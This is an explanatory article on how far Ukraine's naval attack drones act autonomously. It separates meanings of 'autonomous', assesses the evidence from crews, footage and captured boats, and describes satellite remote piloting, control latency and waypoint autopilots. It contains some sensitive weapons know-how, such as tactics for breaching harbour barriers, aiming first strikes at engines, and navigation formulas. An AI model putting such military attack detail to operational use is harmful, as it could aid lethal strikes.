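# How autonomous Ukraine's naval drones are

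## What the boats are, and what "autonomous" means when said of them

Ukraine's naval drones are small, fast motorboats with nobody aboard. Engineers call them uncrewed surface vessels, and newspapers mostly call them "drone boats" or "sea drones". The original kind carries a few hundred kilograms of explosive and explodes against a ship, pier or bridge. Later kinds carry machine guns, rockets, anti-aircraft missiles or small aerial drones, and can return afterwards. *Ucrania asegura haber ganado la primera batalla naval entre drones*, an article on the Spanish news site OKDiario, compares operating one to driving a remote-controlled car, except that the boat has a satellite link and cameras that send images to an operator on land.

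Outsiders first got a good look at one of Ukraine's naval drones in September 2022, when a black, almost kayak-like boat washed up on a rocky shoal in Crimea. It had a waterjet drive, several cameras, impact sensors on the bow and what looked like a satellite antenna. About a month later, a group of such boats pushed into the defended harbour of Sevastopol, then the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. *Ukraine’s Unprecedented Mass Drone Boat Attack Was A Wakeup Call*, published by The War Zone, judged the attack evolutionary rather than revolutionary, but still important.

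Several Ukrainian organisations run their own boats. The Magura family belongs to military intelligence (HUR). HUR says its special unit Group 13 had destroyed nine Russian vessels and damaged five others by August 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new Magura naval platforms strike Russian radar systems in occupied Crimea*. The domestic security service (SBU) has the Sea Baby, and the navy has the Sargan-3000, which entered service in April 2026. The table is only a selection, as Ukraine has fielded at least fifteen types since 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Katran naval drone now armed with 100 km-range strike weapons*.

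| Boat | Operator | Role | Length | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5 | Military intelligence, Group 13 | One-way explosive attack | about 5.5 m | 78 km/h (42 knots); 50 knots in another account |
| Magura V7 | Military intelligence, Group 13 | Explosive attack; carrier for a gun turret or anti-aircraft missiles | 7.2 m | no figure found |
| Sea Baby | Security Service | Explosive attack; newer versions carry a machine gun or rockets | 6 m (original version) | 90 km/h (49 knots) |
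| Katran | Military intelligence, Black Sea Legion | Carrier for torpedoes, guns and anti-aircraft missiles | no figure found | up to 130 km/h (70 knots) |
| Sargan-3000 | Navy | Multi-purpose: explosive attack, gun turret, aerial drones | about 6.9 m | about 50 knots |

These figures are less certain than a table makes them look. OKDiario gives the Magura V5's speed as 78 km/h (about 42 knots), while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new Magura W6P naval drone won't kamikaze* gives 50 knots. The V7's measurements come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine unveils Magura v7 naval drone*, and the Sea Baby's from Dee's *Ukraine unveils new generation of Sea Baby USVs*, a report for the defence publisher Janes. The Katran's speed comes from a feature list in United24 Media. For the Sargan-3000, Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine triumphs in 'first-ever' drone-vs-drone boat battle* gives about 50 knots, and LB.ua's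 *Український морський дрон Sargan 3000 знищив російський безекіпажний катер* (2026) repeats a range of 40 to 55 knots, but OKDiario points out that no official source has confirmed the boat's speed or range. Speed is easy to measure, yet accounts of the best-known model still differ by eight knots, so claims about what its software does deserve much more caution.

### Three meanings of one word

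Reports have at times called each of these boats "autonomous," but the word has three senses here, only one of which concerns decisions.

"Autonomous" often means only that nobody is aboard. In September 2026 the Ukrainian navy released footage of a Sargan-3000 hitting a Russian drone boat with gunfire, and TechRadar headlined its article *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine*. The article describes a remote-controlled 12.7 mm machine gun, and nothing in it suggests that either boat made any decisions on its own. Sea Baby officials told reporters that people pilot their craft remotely from a control centre inside a van, according to UNB.

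A less obvious meaning is endurance. The Ukrainian word *avtonomnist* can mean the time a vessel can stay at sea on its own fuel and supplies. English sailors would call this "endurance", but translators tend to choose the word that looks like the Ukrainian one, so readers learn that a boat can operate "autonomously" for a week. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported that the MV11, a large new Magura that carries aerial drones, is capable of up to seven days of autonomous operation, in an article that also likens the boat to a remotely controlled aircraft carrier. Euromaidan Press gives the Magura V7 48 hours of autonomous missions, or up to seven days with a generator. "Autonomous" must mean endurance here, because a generator can power cameras and radios for longer but can't help a boat distinguish a warship from a civilian ship.

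A boat can be highly autonomous in the sense of endurance while a person still gives the order to attack. The Ukrainian start-up NOAH X has built a 100-kilogram boat that can lie in wait for two days and then strike on command (Euromaidan Press, *A new 100-kilogram Ukrainian drone boat can wait two days, then strike*, 2026).

In the remaining sense, which is the one that matters for law and arms control, "autonomous" means that the machine decides without a person. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A torpedo that homes in on a ship chosen by the crew that fired it doesn't meet this definition, because it engages the target but does not select it.

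The Washington think tank CSIS found no formal definition of "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system" in Ukrainian legislation or policy. Its report, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. CSIS also found that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", or apply it to any platform with a basic automatic function such as navigation. It judged that no system on the battlefield was yet autonomous in the stricter sense of reaching its goals with little or no supervision in a complex and unpredictable setting.

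The study is mostly about aerial drones, lists extending autonomy to sea platforms among the problems still to be solved, and gives production figures only up to 2024, so its judgement cannot settle what a boat launched in late 2026 can do. The point about vocabulary is more reliable, because it explains how a Ukrainian officer can call a boat autonomous in good faith while a colleague steers it with a joystick. It also means that a manufacturer can let foreign buyers think the word means more than the company has claimed.

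As a rough test, if a sentence reads just as well with "uncrewed" in place of "autonomous", it probably makes no claim about decisions. If a number of days or hours follows the word, the sentence is almost certainly about endurance. Sentences that fit neither case are worth a closer look.

### Judging a boat function by function

A boat does several things in the course of an attack, and a person may be involved in some and not in others, so "is this boat autonomous?" is a poor question even once the word is defined. The War Zone could not tell from photographs how the crew of the beached boat of 2022 controlled it, but described three possibilities. An operator might steer it the whole way over a satellite link. The boat might instead follow satellite navigation to the target area by itself, where a pilot hidden nearby would take over by direct radio for the last run. Against a fixed target,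 it might need no one at all after launch. The same hull and antennas could suit all three schemes, but the boat would not be autonomous under the first, would be partly autonomous under the second, and would be autonomous under the third.

CSIS describes Ukrainian firms that each develop a single function, such as target recognition or guidance over the last stretch to the target, as a separate module. Each module is a chip with its software, sometimes with a camera, and is usually smaller than a bar of soap. Customers add modules to a drone, a ground vehicle or a gun turret, so two boats of the same type may have different autonomous functions.

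So the useful unit is the function. An attack at sea breaks down into seven.

| Function | What it consists of | What it looks like with no person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Getting the boat to the target area | An autopilot follows waypoints, the stored positions of a route |
| Position-keeping | Staying near a chosen spot while waiting | Station-keeping: the boat corrects its own drift |
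| Target search | Finding ships and telling one kind from another | Target recognition: software labels objects in the camera image |
| Target choice | Settling which ship to attack | Software picks the ship |
| Final approach | Steering over the last stretch into the target | Terminal homing: the boat's own sensors guide it in |
| Firing | Setting off the charge, shooting a gun, launching a missile | Software or a contact fuse releases the weapon |
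| Coordination | Dividing the work among several boats | A swarm: the boats exchange data and share out tasks |

Each function can have one of four levels of human control. A person may perform the function using the controls, approve an action the boat has selected before it goes ahead, be able to stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, or have no involvement.

Requiring an operator's approval for an attack and allowing the operator to stop one look similar while the crew is connected to the boat, but they differ when the connection fails. A boat that needs approval does not attack, because it can't receive that approval. A boat that attacks unless stopped carries on, because the crew can no longer stop it, and the operator is in practice absent. Assessing a real system therefore requires knowing what it does after losing the link, as well as what the screen shows while the link holds.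 Even careful writing blurs this distinction. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as keeping a "human in the loop", which normally implies approval, but then explains the phrase as the operator's ability to override the machine, which is the power to stop it.

A boat that nobody steers or watches on its final approach would not be an autonomous weapon under the American definition if a person chose its target before launch, for example by entering the coordinates of a pier. Coordinates are not enough against a warship, which may have moved by the time the boat arrives. Someone or something has to find the ship again, and that involves functions that are harder to automate.

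The grid helps clarify vague claims. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Katran Naval Drone Equipped With Long-range Strike Capability* states that the Katran uses artificial intelligence to engage targets accurately. That could refer to search, final approach or firing, with or without a person approving the result. United24 Media lists "automated target acquisition and tracking" for the same boat, which narrows the claim to finding an object and keeping it in view. A person may still choose the target and fire. The Security Service describes its new gun-armed Sea Baby as having automatic capture and target recognition, which belongs in the same place on the grid. None of these phrases, read literally, means that software chooses the target.

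### Ranking the evidence

Public evidence about the boats comes in five kinds, listed below from weakest to strongest as evidence of who or what performed a function. The order would change for other questions. For example, footage is far better than a crewman's word for establishing whether a ship sank.

Statements by makers and officials are the weakest evidence. There are many of them, but most have nothing to do with control. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, puts the combat effectiveness of sea drones at nearly 90%. Whatever exactly that figure counts, it doesn't show who was steering. In *SSU demonstrates new generation of legendary Sea Baby maritime drones*, the head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) calls the new boats even more effective than the old ones, a claim he has an interest in making.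 Nor does a claim become stronger evidence by being repeated. Dee reports the Sea Baby's recognition system only "according to the SBU", and outlets tend to drop that attribution when they repeat one another's claims.

Demonstrations in front of reporters are better evidence. *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) covered the Sea Baby's unveiling for the Associated Press, and a correspondent of Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military news site, attended a closed presentation of the Magura W6P patrol boat. Visitors can check that the boat exists and that the turret turns, and may see the operator's console if the hosts allow it. But the hosts choose the conditions, and a turret that tracks an object smoothly looks the same whether software or a skilled operator is controlling it.

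Combat footage shows real conditions, but the viewer sees only what the owner releases. The navy's video of the Sargan-3000's September fight was edited and gave no date, time or location, and neither OKDiario nor TechRadar found independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware could not tell how long the fight lasted. The navy calls the gun an "automatic turret", while OKDiario describes a remote weapon station, a motorised mount that someone fires from a distance while looking through a camera. The video fits both descriptions. After seven drone boats sank a Russian corvette in the Libyan port of Benghazi, Ukraine's president published pictures from the cameras of two of them. The type of boat could still only be guessed from photographs, according to Newsbomb's *Με 7 θαλάσσια drones βύθισαν την ρωσική κορβέτα οι Ουκρανοί*. Footage of a hull growing larger until the picture cuts out is equally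 good evidence for a steady pilot and for terminal homing.

Crews know the answer at first hand, so their accounts rank higher. But they work under military secrecy, speak with permission, and usually appear under call signs that outsiders can't check. They are also more candid about some subjects than others. An officer of the Black Sea Legion with the call sign "Devyatyi" told Militarnyi that the Katran's official range was 1,600 km but that real missions had gone as far as 3,000 km. This suggests that official figures can understate a boat's capabilities as well as exaggerate them. Crew testimony is most convincing when it gives mundane, specific details, such as which control the pilot holds, how long the shift lasts, and what happens when the picture freezes.

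Examination of a captured boat is the best evidence there is, and the clearest example comes from another war. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit the Saudi frigate *Al-Madinah* with an explosive boat in January 2017. Five weeks later the United Arab Emirates let investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, inspect a captured boat that Emirati forces attributed to the Houthis. Conflict Armament Research's *Anatomy of a ‘Drone Boat’* (2017) records what they found on a converted 10-metre patrol boat:

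- a home-made control box of riveted aluminium, with a computer and a Farsi-marked keyboard;
- six sockets on the box, four of which the team identified by trying the plugs they found aboard: camera, GPS antenna, throttle and power supply;
- a video camera on a rotating mount, and next to it a GPS antenna and an autopilot compass;
- a small motor that pushed the throttle lever back and forth by turning a threaded bar, with sensors at both ends of the lever's travel.

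From these parts the investigators concluded that a distant operator could watch live video, follow the boat's position and control its speed. They found no motor on the steering wheel or the outboard engines, and the boat's hydraulic steering could not turn the engines in response to electrical commands. They inferred, partly from the compass and manufacturers' manuals, that there was a hydraulic autopilot unit somewhere under the rear deck. They did not report what was stored in the computer, but wrote that analysing it would probably reveal more about outside support.

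The guidance computer of a captured Houthi boat, which the Pentagon called the Shark-33, held 90 sets of coordinates, according to a 2017 US Department of Defense briefing reproduced by The War Zone. It may or may not be the same hull, but Sutton writes in *Yemen Houthi USV Guide* that the captured 33-foot conversions look consistent with one another.

Those 90 entries show that the computer stored positions, which no photograph or video could have shown, so the system did more than relay joystick commands. The boat could probably run to a given point by itself. That would suit a force whose boats, as Sutton notes, do not depend on robust satellite communications. The entries alone don't show whether they were waypoints, targets or leftovers from trials, or whether the boat ever followed them without a person watching. Officials also said at the time that the boat could track and engage moving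 targets. A list of fixed positions doesn't demonstrate that, so the claim rests on their statement even though the boat was captured.

One Ukrainian boat has had a comparable examination outside the war zone. In May 2026 Greek fishermen found a five-metre drone boat in a sea cave on the island of Lefkada, moving in circles with its engine running, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). It had a camera and a Starlink satellite terminal on deck. Greek specialists took it apart. They reconstructed its movements from its GPS unit and identified it as Ukrainian from serial numbers, software settings and handwritten notes, according to Τα Νέα's *Λευκάδα* (2026). Ukraine's foreign ministry later apologised, according to the headline of Радіо Свобода's *У МЗС України вибачилися перед Грецією через морський дрон біля Лефкади*. The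 model is still in dispute. The Maritime Executive identified it as a Magura V3, while the Greek broadcaster Star, in *Λευκάδα*, named a type called Mamai. UFORCE, the company that builds the Magura, denied that the boat was its own.

The two press summaries of the Greek findings differ on what failed. Star reports that a fault cut the boat off from its operator and that the self-destruct system also failed. in.gr's *Το πρώτο πόρισμα για το ουκρανικό θαλάσσιο drone στη Λευκάδα* (2026) puts the fault in the navigation system, and adds that the examination established neither the starting point nor the target. The difference matters because a boat that drifts off when it loses its operator was relying on that operator, while one with broken navigation might have got lost under any form of control. Data from the mission computer could in principle settle the question. As the regional news site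 trikalaenimerosi.gr explained in *Λευκάδα*, stored waypoints and the last commands received would show whether someone was steering, a stored programme was running or the system had malfunctioned. Until the Greek military publishes that log, Lefkada is good evidence that the boat had a satellite link and an operator, but weak evidence about what a working boat of the same type does when it loses its link.

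## How crews steer the boats

To steer a drone boat from shore, a person needs a picture from the boat and a way of sending commands back. On the boats that Ukraine sends across the Black Sea, both usually travel by satellite:

1. A camera films what lies ahead. The Sea Baby has a powerful infrared camera, which also works at night, according to The Telegraph's *How we blew up Russia’s Kerch bridge*, an interview with Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych of the SBU.
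2. A terminal on the boat sends the picture up to a satellite. The Sea Baby has one terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and another satellite beacon besides.
3. The satellite passes the picture to a ground station, and the internet carries it from there to the crew.
4. The operator watches the picture on a screen, with a map of the boat's track.
5. The operator moves a joystick or lever, and the command travels back the same way.
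6. Electronics on board turn the command into a change of throttle or steering.

How a boat turns depends on its drive. The first prototype, from the summer of 2022, had an outboard motor, and its successor had a jet-ski drive inside the hull, according to Naval News' *Seen For First Time* (2025). Instead of a rudder, a water jet has a swivelling nozzle at the stern. The stream of water pushes the stern to one side, so the boat turns well only while the engine is pumping hard. Throttle and steering therefore affect each other, and handling the boat takes practice. A pilot from Group 13 compared it to jeweller's work and said that squeezing a little could be enough to lose control, as Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina reported for CNN in *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis sunk a Russian warship*. New operators also had to learn to allow for inertia, wind and waves,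 according to NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024).

The first boats relied on Starlink alone, and their first mission failed when Starlink did not work near Crimea. Ukrainska Pravda's *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the SBU's newest boats had three interconnected communication systems, and puts the cost of such a system at more than $300,000. The market price of an entire Magura V5 is about $250,000, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). The figures concern different agencies' boats and may not count the same things, but they suggest that the communications link is among the most expensive parts of a boat.

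In September 2025, Starlink worked well over Crimea but generally not over Russia proper, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rolled back Crimea’s air defenses* (2025). A boat bound for Novorossiysk, the Russian port to which much of the Black Sea Fleet has withdrawn, presumably needs another link for the end of its trip.

### Consoles, vans and bunkers

In July 2023 a pilot with the call sign "Shark" opened a long black briefcase on a lakeside jetty for a CNN team. It held several screens, joysticks, levers and switches with covers to prevent accidental use, and one switch was labelled "blast", as Shukla, Marquardt and Tarasova reported in *Rare access to Ukraine’s sea drones*. In March 2024 Group 13 showed the BBC a similar case with a red toggle switch for "manual detonation", according to BBC's *Ukraine war*. The word "manual" suggests that the charge can also go off another way,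 such as on contact.

The equipment looked much the same when the Associated Press visited Group 13 in December 2025. The group's crews controlled both the V5 and the larger, missile-carrying V7 from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches, according to the agency's report, published in The Independent as *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025).

The SBU steers the Sea Baby from a bigger installation, a van with a bank of screens and controls, Lukatsky and Gatopoulos reported in October 2025. A reporter for The Economist watched a test in which someone in a white van on the beach controlled an empty boat (*How Ukraine's naval drones hold Russia's warships at bay*, 2025). That boat belonged to the Barracuda Battalion, an army unit based in the Mykolaiv region. The test shows that Ukrainian units outside the intelligence services also steer boats from vans,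 but it isn't evidence about Magura or Sea Baby crews.

On some of the best-known missions, crews steered the boats from Kyiv. The operators who sank the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* off Crimea in February 2024 were working there, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Target and eliminate*. The article puts them over a thousand kilometres from the ship, though the straight-line distance is nearer 700. A general with the call sign "Borets" described their workplace as two computers, a control panel, a table and a comfortable chair. The SBU also piloted its boats from Kyiv when it attacked the bridge between Russia and Crimea in July 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *SBU unveils new details of marine drone attack on Crimean Bridge* (2023). The operator's distance from the boat matters little because the signal passes through a satellite anyway. Group 13's commander told the BBC that he could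 control a boat from anywhere in the world with an internet connection.

According to Ukrainska Pravda, a team of operators steered the boats on the SBU's early missions, and a head of mission could forbid an attack on a ship they came across. The SBU had no naval experience, so the navy lent it a small group of advisers, who taught the operators how to get through storms and plan routes using old pilot maps. During the raid on Sevastopol in October 2022, a vice-admiral who had grown up in the city took charge of "every metre" of the boats' passage through its bays. It is unclear from the account whether he steered the boats himself or told the operators where to turn.

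Group 13 has recruited civilians who already knew how to fly or drive drones, and shipbuilding specialists who look for weak points in Russian ships and simulate attacks on them, according to NV. Running a Magura V5 takes only a few people, including the operator, according to Odessa Journal's *How many Russian ships have already been sunk by the Ukrainian drone Magura V5*. A Sea Baby operator with the call sign "Scout" told Lukatsky and Gatopoulos that crew cohesion was probably the most important thing, which suggests that a Sea Baby also takes more than one person to run.

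Most descriptions of the equipment come from visits that the services arranged. The services asked the Associated Press not to reveal where its visits took place, and the team that CNN met in 2023 set strict rules on filming. Solohub's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit responsible for high-profile strikes* discloses that the American broadcaster PBS let Group 13's agency review some of its footage before it aired. Several of the boats that reporters watched were on lakes or rivers and were not under fire.

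The accounts of the Magura are also less independent than they look. CNN's pilot "13", the BBC's "Thirteenth", NV's "the Thirteenth", Ukrainska Pravda's "Thirteen" and the Associated Press's "13th" are almost certainly the same officer, the commander of Group 13, so the five interviews should count as one source.

An operator can be essential to every attack and still use a joystick for only a small part of the trip. At a demonstration in early 2024, Ataman and colleagues watched a Magura make tight turns at speed on autopilot. The pilot told them that crews could programme the long crossing in advance and that the final run was "often" manual, so some final runs may not have been. NV similarly reports that the boats spend most of a mission on autopilot and that the crew takes over for the attack.

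Lukashevych told The Telegraph what it felt like to be at the controls as a boat raced towards the bridge. LB.ua's *SBU about updated Sea Baby maritime drones* (2024) cites an interview with a counterintelligence officer who operated one of the boats that hit it. The officer may be Lukashevych or the pilot of another boat. The SBU's own people describe the boats in that attack as steered by people, even though the service has good reason to advertise clever software.

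### Why Ukraine put people at the controls

In *From cloud to kill zone*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kasapoğlu (2026) argues that human control was more adaptable than full autonomy and quicker to field. He credits the two-way satellite link with making human control possible. He bases this judgement on published writings and does not test it against an actual autonomous boat. The history of the first boats supports his view fairly well, at least on how quickly human control could be fielded.

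The SBU gave the job to four engineers in May 2022, and they had only a fishing boat to build with, according to Naval News. An SBU general with the call sign "Hunter" had seen a Starlink terminal on a large cargo drone and wondered why one would not work on a boat full of explosives. In June the team was racing an ordinary outboard motorboat with a Starlink terminal around a reservoir. By July test boats were covering 200 to 300 km, and in mid-September the first group set off for Sevastopol, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

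Starlink gave the engineers a ready-made solution to their hardest problem, long-range communication. Others, notably Iran, had already built armed uncrewed boats, but short-range communications had always limited them, as Naval News points out. With a satellite link, a pilot could stay hundreds of miles away and still see where the boat was going. A boat that found warships by itself would have needed software trained on examples to recognise them. In the summer of 2022 the boats had not yet been on a mission, so there were no recordings from them to use for training. In December 2025, Group 13's commander told the Associated Press that Ukraine had a "huge amount" of operational data for training such software.

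Crews have adapted when their plans met obstacles. Russian harbours have floating barriers with chains and nets, and operators learned to find the weakest point and jump the boat over it at speed. Ukrainska Pravda reports that if the operator decides a boat can't get past, the crew detonates the first boat of the group to clear a path for the rest. Operators also redirected a whole group to the *Tsezar Kunikov* when their original target moved out of reach.

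According to Euromaidan Press, one boat in the bridge attack was heading for a railway support beneath a passing train when the crew realised that the train carried no flammable cargo and redirected the boat. A person watching the screen could decide this on the spot. A programmer could in principle write a rule for it, but would have to anticipate the situation first.

These stories come from the services themselves and are mostly about missions that succeeded. The train story, for example, comes from an SBU documentary, which would be less likely to feature a crew that improvised badly. The stories show that human control let crews change plans late, but not how often those changes were improvements.

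### What remote piloting costs

Crews need training, probably in large numbers. The accounts imply that each boat has its own pilot during an attack. If so, the ten Maguras that Group 13 used against the missile boat *Ivanovets* in 2024 needed ten pilots, and more if pilots took breaks. The navy's institute in Odesa has planned a separate study programme in operating uncrewed surface vessels, according to Militarnyi's *Marine drone operators of the Ukrainian Navy will be trained in Odesa*. dev.ua's *The government has opened the market for training NRC and water drone operators* reports that the government has also extended a training market to sea-drone operators, which once covered only aerial drone pilots.

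The work is also tiring. Borets told Ukrainska Pravda that the chair has to be ergonomic because the operator will sit in it for a day or two. The hunt for the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* in March 2024 lasted almost two days, and the commander told the BBC that he finished his work "as exhausted as a squeezed lemon". In an earlier attack, on the intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs*, the crew caught up with the ship at half past midnight and the Russians kept firing until about seven in the morning. Continuous manual steering is hard even without an enemy. To show off an early boat's handling, the developers spent about three hours steering it by hand around a reservoir so that its track spelled out an insult to a Russian warship on the map. One of them recalled having sore fingers afterwards.

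Both services want software to take over some of this work. After the bridge attack, the SBU's team asked for artificial intelligence "to reduce the human factor to a minimum", according to The Telegraph. Group 13's commander expects AI to improve targeting and lighten the operators' workload, according to The Independent. So the services had a reason to automate besides Russian jamming, and a new "AI" feature on a boat may be there mainly to help a tired pilot.

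Operators can still be targets even though they aren't on the boats. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Catches Russian Mole Inside of its Sea Drone Program* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the SBU announced the arrest of a serviceman in the Ukrainian navy's own drone brigade. He was supposed to give Russia the locations of bases used by boat operators, along with storage sites and routes, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains enemy mole preparing attack on Sea Baby and Magura naval drones*. The SBU says Russia planned an air strike on the units. A control centre in a van can at least move.

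Above all, crews need a working link to steer the boats. The crew chasing the *Ivan Khurs* lost both the video feed and control when the boats were about a hundred metres from the ship.

### Half a second at 42 knots

Even when the link works perfectly, the operator sees a slightly old picture, and the boat has moved farther by the time the command arrives.

Take a Magura V5 at 42 knots, which is 21.6 metres per second, and suppose that half a second passes between the camera capturing an image and the boat responding to it. In that time the boat travels

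21.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 10.8 m,

or about 11 metres, twice its own length.

The half second is an assumption, but a reasonable one. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, and compressing and displaying the video takes time as well. The distance to the satellite can matter even more. Many communications satellites are geostationary, staying about 36,000 km above one point on the equator. The picture and the command each have to go up and back down, a total of about 144,000 km, which takes nearly half a second at the speed of light. The total delay would then be closer to a whole second, in which the boat would travel 22 metres. Starlink's satellites orbit at around 550 km, so the same four trips take less than a hundredth of a second, although routing and processing add to that.

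Here is how those distances compare with the approximate lengths of ships that Magura crews have attacked:

| Target | Length | 11 m as share of length | 22 m as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serna-class landing craft | 26 m | 42% | 85% |
| *Ivanovets*, missile boat | 56 m | 20% | 39% |
| *Sergey Kotov*, patrol ship | 94 m | 12% | 23% |
| *Tsezar Kunikov*, landing ship | 113 m | 10% | 19% |

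The 11 metres is how far the boat travels during the delay, not how far it misses by. The delay does no harm if the boat is already pointing at the middle of a stationary ship. If the ship is crossing the boat's path at 20 knots, it moves about 5 metres in half a second, but a pilot aiming at the middle of the *Sergey Kotov* has 47 metres to spare on either side. A half-second delay will therefore rarely make the boat miss a large ship on a steady course.

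Video delay can change where the boat hits. Crews usually aim the first strike at the engines to stop the ship, a member of the Magura development team told Ukrainska Pravda. Delay is a bigger problem when the ship is turning. The *Sergey Kotov* would show its stern one moment and make a sharp 90-degree turn a few seconds later, the commander told NV. Pilots also have to dodge gunfire, and at night they use the tracer rounds to see where it is coming from. A pilot making quick corrections from delayed video can easily overcorrect.

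A bridge can't turn away, but its supports are much narrower targets than the side of a warship. In the July 2023 bridge attack, one Sea Baby missed its railway support because of a communication delay and hit the road section instead, according to Euromaidan Press. The publication doesn't give the length of the delay but reports that the control link did not depend on Starlink. A slower satellite link might therefore explain the miss, but a brief interruption at the wrong moment might too.

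## Transit and waiting on autopilot

A half-second delay matters when a boat is closing on a ship but makes almost no difference on the open sea, and for most of a crossing nobody has to steer by hand. A drone boat can cross the Black Sea using much the same autopilot technique that yachts and fishing boats have used for decades.

### Following a stored route

Someone first plots the route as a chain of waypoints and loads it into the boat. Storage is no constraint: Saab makes a ship's navigation unit, the R5, that holds 4,000 waypoints and 128 routes. Once the boat is under way, the autopilot runs through a short loop, typically about once a second or faster:

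1. It gets a position fix, normally from satellite navigation.
2. It calculates how far the boat is to the left or right of the line between the last waypoint and the next one. Sailors call this the cross-track error.
3. It calculates a heading that will bring the boat back to the line at a gentle angle.
4. It compares that heading with the compass and turns the jet nozzle or rudder until the two agree.
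5. When the boat comes within a set distance of the next waypoint, it moves on to the following leg.

The second step is simple trigonometry. Suppose the leg runs on bearing β, the boat is a distance d from the last waypoint, and the bearing from that waypoint to the boat is θ. The cross-track error is then

e = d × sin(θ − β).

If the leg runs due east (90°) and the boat is 10 km along it but bears 91° from the last waypoint, then e = 10,000 m × sin 1°, or about 175 metres to the right of the line. (Very long legs also need a correction for the curvature of the Earth.)

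A common way to do the third step is to aim at a point on the line a distance L ahead, which gives a correction angle of arctan(e/L). If L is 1,000 metres, the boat in the example turns about 10° to the left, and the angle shrinks as the boat gets closer to the line.

A steady one-knot current across the path of a boat doing 22 knots requires a constant correction of about 2.6°. With the simple rule above, the boat would settle 45 metres to one side of the line, where the correction just cancels the current. Better autopilots remove this error by increasing the correction for as long as the boat is off the line.

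The developers of the Magura V5 gave its cruising speed as 22 knots, according to Militarnyi's *MAGURA V5 marine drone developed in Ukraine*. That is 40.7 km/h, so a crossing of 300 km, about the straight-line distance from Odesa to Sevastopol, takes

300 km ÷ 40.7 km/h = 7.4 hours.

At its top speed of 42 knots the boat would need just under four hours, but would burn far more fuel per kilometre.

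A cheap autopilot may only hold a compass heading without checking the boat's position. Over those 7.4 hours, a one-knot cross-current would carry such a boat almost 14 km off its route. The word "autopilot" in a specification can mean either this kind or one that also fixes the boat's position.

### What the crew does during a crossing

The Group 13 pilot who spoke to Ataman and colleagues about the *Ivanovets* said that a pilot monitors the boat throughout its passage, even when the crew has programmed the route in advance.

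Russian forces began hunting the boats with helicopters and warplanes in 2024. Group 13's commander told journalists, including Ukrainska Pravda's, that by late 2025 they were using nearly every type of aircraft they had in Crimea for the search. An autopilot that only follows a route can't detect a helicopter. It holds a steady course and speed, which makes the boat easier to hit, so a person has to spot the threat and take over.

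The plan can also go out of date during transit. A ship doing 12 knots travels more than 160 km in 7.4 hours. "Borets" told Ukrainska Pravda that on the night Group 13 sank the *Tsezar Kunikov*, its boats were heading to attack a convoy that started moving only a few hours before they were due to arrive. The stored route then led to the wrong place, so the crew had to change it.

Planning also depends on the weather. The Black Sea is more or less suitable for testing small boats from late March to early November, according to the same article, and bad weather delayed the start of the mission against the *Ivan Khurs*. Missions are evidently possible outside those months, since Group 13 sank both the *Ivanovets* and the *Tsezar Kunikov* in February, but someone has to judge whether a 5.5-metre boat can handle the waves on a given night.

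Crossings are getting longer. In January 2026, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put the range of the country's sea drones at up to 1,500 km, which takes about 37 hours to cover at 22 knots. A crew could steer a boat by hand for that long in shifts, but that would be a poor use of trained pilots.

### The evidence that the boats have it

The published specification of the Magura V5 includes an autopilot and "automatic GNSS, inertial, and visual navigation", according to Army Recognition's *UMEX 2024 Ukrainian company STE unveils MAGURA V5 USV for first time*. GNSS is the general term for GPS and similar systems. Inertial navigation estimates position by adding up measurements of the boat's own acceleration and turning. It needs no outside signal, but its errors build up with time, so in ordinary conditions it mostly fills gaps between satellite fixes. (How well it copes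 when Russia jams those signals is a question for the discussion of jamming below.)

The third item, "visual navigation", is harder to interpret. It could mean that software compares the camera image with stored pictures of a coastline, though there is little to compare in the middle of the Black Sea, or that a person steers by watching the video. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Swarm at Sea* lists "first-person-view cameras" in the corresponding place, which show a pilot the view from the boat. It is also unclear whether "automatic" applies to all three methods or only to the first.

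Zablotskyi, a naval warfare expert at Defence Express, gives the same three methods and the same cruising speed and endurance. So many identical details probably come from one manufacturer's sheet. The repetition makes it more likely that the sheet contained those words, but it isn't further evidence about the boat.

StrategyPage's *Special Operations* (2025) describes the autopilot's purpose most explicitly, saying that it saves the operator from having to manoeuvre the boat over long stretches of open water. This is plausible, but the article gives no source for it. The article also places Novorossiysk a thousand kilometres from Crimea, while Clark's *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics* gives 300 km, which is much nearer the truth.

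Crew testimony is better evidence. CNN and NV both reported accounts of autopilot crossings, though these almost certainly came from the same officer.

If the Magura that made tight turns in front of CNN's reporters was really on autopilot, software could steer it directly. Following a long route also requires good position-fixing, which tight turns near the shore don't test.

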